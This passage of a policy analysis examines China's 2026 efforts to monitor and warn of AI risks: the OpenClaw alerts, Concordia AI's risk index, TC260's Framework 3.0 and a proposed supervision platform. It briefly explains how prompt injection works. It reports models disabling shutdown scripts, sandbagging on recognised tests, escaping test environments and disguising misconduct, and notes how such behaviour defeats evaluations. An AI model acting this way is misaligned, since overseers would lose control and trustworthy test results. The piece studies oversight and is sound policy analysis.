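Enforcement is a bigger problem, because no binding Chinese rule sets a threshold for catastrophic abilities. The paper leaves open whether regulators or developers should set one. The CAC could refuse to register a model that exceeded a threshold, but registration applies only to public services. According to Concordia AI's summary of a *Science* article by Chinese legal experts, the country's rules exempt scientific research and the open-source release of models. A developer could therefore publish a dangerous model for anyone to download without registering it.

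Voluntary promises have a poor record. Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and Zhang and colleagues report that none has done so. In February 2026 the American company Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues cite this record as a reason to write such policies into law. But a government that wants its AI industry to lead the world would face some of the same pressure to set thresholds high or overlook a failed test.

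Frontier safety policies would also do little about an agent that had already escaped its operator. For such cases, Zhang and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power watch for signs of a model copying itself and cut off the hardware it is using. TC260 wrote its guide for AI service providers, so the companies renting out computing power would need their own emergency plans.

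## Monitoring and warnings in 2026

In early 2026, several Chinese authorities issued public warnings about OpenClaw, an AI agent that people install on a computer or a rented cloud server to read web pages and operate other software for them. The authorities didn't need a new organisation to issue these warnings.

### The OpenClaw alerts

On 5 February the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's National Vulnerability Database published an early warning about "relatively high security risks" in certain versions of OpenClaw, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. In mid-March CNCERT issued a broader warning about known vulnerabilities, malicious plugins, misunderstood instructions and prompt injection. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page. When a user asks an AI agent to summarise the page, the agent treats the hidden text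 as a command and may send the user's private data to the attacker.

A week later the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after OpenClaw's lobster mascot. The manual added that OpenClaw could help spread misinformation. The phrase soon passed a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT's warning more than 100,000 times. The warnings reached the public, but these figures do not measure how many people changed a setting or removed the software.

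The effect on institutions is easier to trace. CNCERT wrote separate advice for ordinary users, companies, cloud providers and developers. TC260 drafted a practice guide that covers OpenClaw from installation to removal. An industry alliance began testing the cloud platforms that host the agent, and researchers from CAICT and two universities disclosed a vulnerability along with a patch. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (AI Safety in China, 2026) describes a 90-page TC260 report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two.

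Existing channels could carry the alerts about OpenClaw because many of its weaknesses resembled those of ordinary software. A software flaw affects particular versions, and the developer can usually patch it. But if a model became much better at designing pathogens, there would be no faulty version to report, and it is hard to see how either the vulnerability database or CNCERT would detect the change.

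TC260 may eventually help close this gap. On 20 March it set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, with a CNCERT official among the vice-chairs. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". The six priorities TC260 published on 4 April were more immediate and included agents, data protection and the grading of AI applications.

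### New duties for agents and companion chatbots

In May the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. The guidelines call on developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, according to the Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (AsiaOne, 2026). They list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and system vulnerabilities. They also call for users to keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions.

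Suppose a company's agent pays invoices, and a criminal uses a forged email to trick it into sending them money. The company discovers the problem when its software flags an unfamiliar account. An employee intervenes by pausing the agent, then blocks further losses by withdrawing its access to the bank. To recover, the company tries to reverse the payments and restores its records. This is monitoring and emergency response inside one company. None of the four abilities involves telling anyone else, so a second company with the same agent could fall for the same email an hour later.

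A team at Tianjin University built and tested AIR, a program that detects an AI agent's mistakes as the agent runs, guides it through containment and repair, and writes a new rule to prevent a repeat. AIR succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at each stage, but it works through the agent's own tools and so depends on the agent cooperating. In separate simulations at Fudan University, weaker agents did harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised their misconduct as legitimate behaviour.

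A narrower regulation on companion chatbots, in force since 15 July, puts a firmer duty on providers. If a user appears to be considering suicide, the provider must take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The CAC originally proposed that a human take over the conversation, but softened this in the final version. The provider therefore has to monitor, alert someone and respond, but for a danger to one person's life that it can usually recognise from the conversation.

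### Measuring the risk of frontier models

Concordia AI runs China's most developed public effort to monitor catastrophic AI risks. Its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracks models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia AI described the method and its first results, for the third quarter of 2025, in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

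The platform uses existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks. Some measure capability, such as whether a model can exploit a software vulnerability or correct errors in a laboratory procedure. Others measure safety, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, how well it withstands 31 known methods of tricking it, and how honest it is. Each model receives a capability score and a safety score, and its risk index reflects both. If two models score equally on tests of dangerous biology, but one refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests and the other 30 per cent, the second has the higher index. The index can also rise when a new model is more capable than its predecessor but refuses harmful requests no more often.

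Concordia AI found that models that reason at length before answering were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. Over the preceding year, the highest index recorded had risen by 17 per cent for chemical risks, 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biological risks and 50 per cent for loss of control. The best score on one test of exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7. Safeguards were patchy, and on one set of harmful biology questions only 15 per cent of models refused more than 80 per cent of the time.

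The results in 2026 were more worrying. AI Safety in China reported on 29 May that safeguards against misuse had improved in the first quarter, while safety on loss of control had stagnated. On 12 August it reported that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. If it changed the tests or how it combines the scores, that could explain part of the increase.

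A risk index is most useful for spotting slow trends across the industry. A regulator could have learned from the 2025 figures that cyber abilities were growing quickly, and asked developers for stronger safeguards before a serious attack. But a 50 per cent rise in the index does not mean that a catastrophe has become 50 per cent more likely. The index also can't show what people are doing with a model today, or what a company has built but not released.

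Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, create another difficulty because their safety scores apply to the version the developer released, and a user may later remove the safeguards. Two legal scholars at Tongji University, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, have pointed out that China has no adequate way to assess the risks of these models or track how they spread. They proposed a permanent national centre to do the assessments.

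The government's own testers have started to assess similar risks. In February CAICT added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse to its safety benchmark. Its first results of the year covered agents on phones and other devices, which rarely produced harmful content but often failed to refuse unsafe tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and it publishes results without naming the models. Officials and developers can learn about a general weakness from such results, but a hospital or a bank can't use them to decide which product to avoid.

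### From Xi's Shanghai speech to Framework 3.0

Xi returned to the subject on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The second of his four observations was about strengthening risk awareness and keeping AI secure and controllable, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He said AI should always remain under human control, and asked countries not to stretch the idea of national security too far or put their own security above that of others. Unlike his remarks to the Politburo, this speech was public and addressed a foreign audience as well as his own officials.

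On 14 September, within two months of Xi's remarks, TC260 released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework at the opening of China's cybersecurity week. The framework uses the heading of Xi's second observation as a guiding principle. The drafters included a research academy and a technical centre that work on internet policy, under the CAC's guidance, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

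In the preface to its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 raises a new kind of concern, that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own development as models learn and improve themselves recursively. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what people can foresee and control. Zheng Nanning, who lectured the Politburo in April 2025, had used very similar words on his Shanghai slide that July. The resemblance doesn't prove that he influenced the text, but an idea from one scientist's presentation now also appeared in a document written under the regulator's guidance.

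TC260 also treats loss of control as something that has already begun. In 2024 it said only that it could not rule out a future AI seeking power. The new version cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, or deliberately did worse on a test once they recognised it as one. It also mentions a model that broke out of its test environment and into a real outside system to improve its score. This seems to refer to the July intrusion by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

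Such behaviour is a problem for monitoring because Concordia AI and CAICT both depend on tests, and a model that hides its abilities during a test would receive a reassuring score. TC260 acknowledges that these cases challenge the validity of safety evaluations. It adds in its section on cyberattacks that agents pursuing a legitimate task might decide by themselves to launch an attack, and in severe cases could cause widespread incidents without warning (无预警).

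The fifth principle, on preventing loss of control, contains the closest link to Xi's April 2025 speech. TC260 calls for work towards a system of "laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response" (法律法规、技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系). The last three items repeat Xi's clause exactly. The verb 推动构建 means to promote the building of something, so seventeen months after the speech TC260 still described the system as a thing to be built.

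TC260's framework gives separate guidance to those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI, and its longest appendix is a risk management framework for agents. According to the state broadcaster 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and evaluation, while companies build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal and set up emergency procedures to find, locate and deal with problems. Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped draft the framework, described three layers of checks, in which a company assesses itself, a third party verifies the result, and regulators carry out reviews and spot checks.

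Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that trade bodies could tell users and security firms about incidents and official notices. This would give companies a way to learn of each other's discoveries, which the May guidelines on agents lack.

Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, said China still lacked, and urgently needed, regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. These are ordinary technical checks, so routine tests for self-improvement or deception are probably further off.

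Framework 3.0 is guidance, like the earlier versions. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, expects it to have some influence on companies because regulators can use it as a yardstick. He made the comparison in a television interview reproduced in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

### A supervision platform, and what it would look for

The most specific official proposal for a warning system came from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In a September article in the CAC's magazine, Chen called for an AI security supervision platform to strengthen risk monitoring and provide early warnings. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also wanted stronger security reviews, closer coordination between departments and faster progress on AI laws.

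Chen first warned of hostile forces that use generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict, which he called a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security". He also listed AI-assisted cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, foreign intelligence agencies that collect data with automated tools, Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products, foreign technology restrictions, and changes in warfare. According to Reuters, he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as possible dangers to infrastructure. Neither account of the article mentions an AI system that escapes human control.

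The choice of threats matters because each requires different surveillance. Detecting political rumours requires reading what people write and working out who is spreading them. Data leaks to foreign chatbots would show up in users' internet traffic. A model that is copying itself or hiding its abilities would show up in test results and in the logs of the company that runs it. A platform designed to detect rumours and leaks would give the state more information about its citizens and could still miss such a model. Chen did not say which body should operate the platform, and one run by an intelligence ministry would be hard for outsiders to check.

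In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the Shanghai conference, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) report that contacts close to the regulators said "safety" in practice means security and control of information. The same contacts said that officials paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and that the leading labs hardly treated loss of control as a priority. An earlier issue of AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

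There is also good evidence that officials take loss of control seriously. TC260 has given it more space in each version of its framework, the May guidelines name a form of it, and Xi has spoken about human control in public. Private conversations at a July conference can't reflect a document released in September. The two bodies of evidence are compatible if officials see loss of control as a serious future danger but spend most of their effort on content and cybersecurity, where they already have staff and laws and deal with incidents daily. In that case, a platform built soon would mostly handle content and cybersecurity.

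### Who checks the companies?

A warning system also needs information that companies might prefer not to share. Anthropic has advocated independent monitors who work inside AI companies, and a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne found that China has not proposed anything similar. Chinese standards do allow developers to commission third-party safety assessments, and they anticipate that outside bodies and security researchers will test and audit open models.

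An outside assessor usually sees a finished model for a limited time. A monitor inside the company could also follow models in training, read internal incident reports and notice if staff ignored a bad result. But outsiders can examine a Chinese open-weight model without the developer's permission, which they can't do with most American companies' closed models. In August, the British government's AI Security Institute showed the value of this scrutiny when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the controls of the institute's test environment. By late October, AI Safety in China was reporting that Kimi had moved to curb offensive cyber use.

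The three layers of checks in Framework 3.0 would give outside assessors a regular role, but the framework can't require a company to hire one. An assessor that the developer chooses and pays may also not be independent. The regulators' spot checks would be a stronger safeguard if they cover dangerous abilities as well as banned content.

### Progress towards a law

Legal scholars have drafted several versions of legislation that could make such recommendations binding. In spring 2026, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to its model law that would require monitoring, early warning and emergency response throughout the life of large general-purpose models and agents. According to AI Safety in China, developers would have to guard against catastrophes caused by loss of control or by one failure setting off others. Scholars at the China University of Political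 Science and Law asked for similar mechanisms. A group at Nanjing University proposed a 13-page basic law that would leave the details to later regulations.

None of these is a government bill. Two articles in state media in April argued against a unified law. One argued that "conditions are not ripe" because fixed rules would struggle to keep up with the technology. Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August that China was speeding up research into broader legislation. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the government had published a draft, opened the platform Chen wanted, put one agency in charge of AI warnings or held a national drill for an AI emergency.
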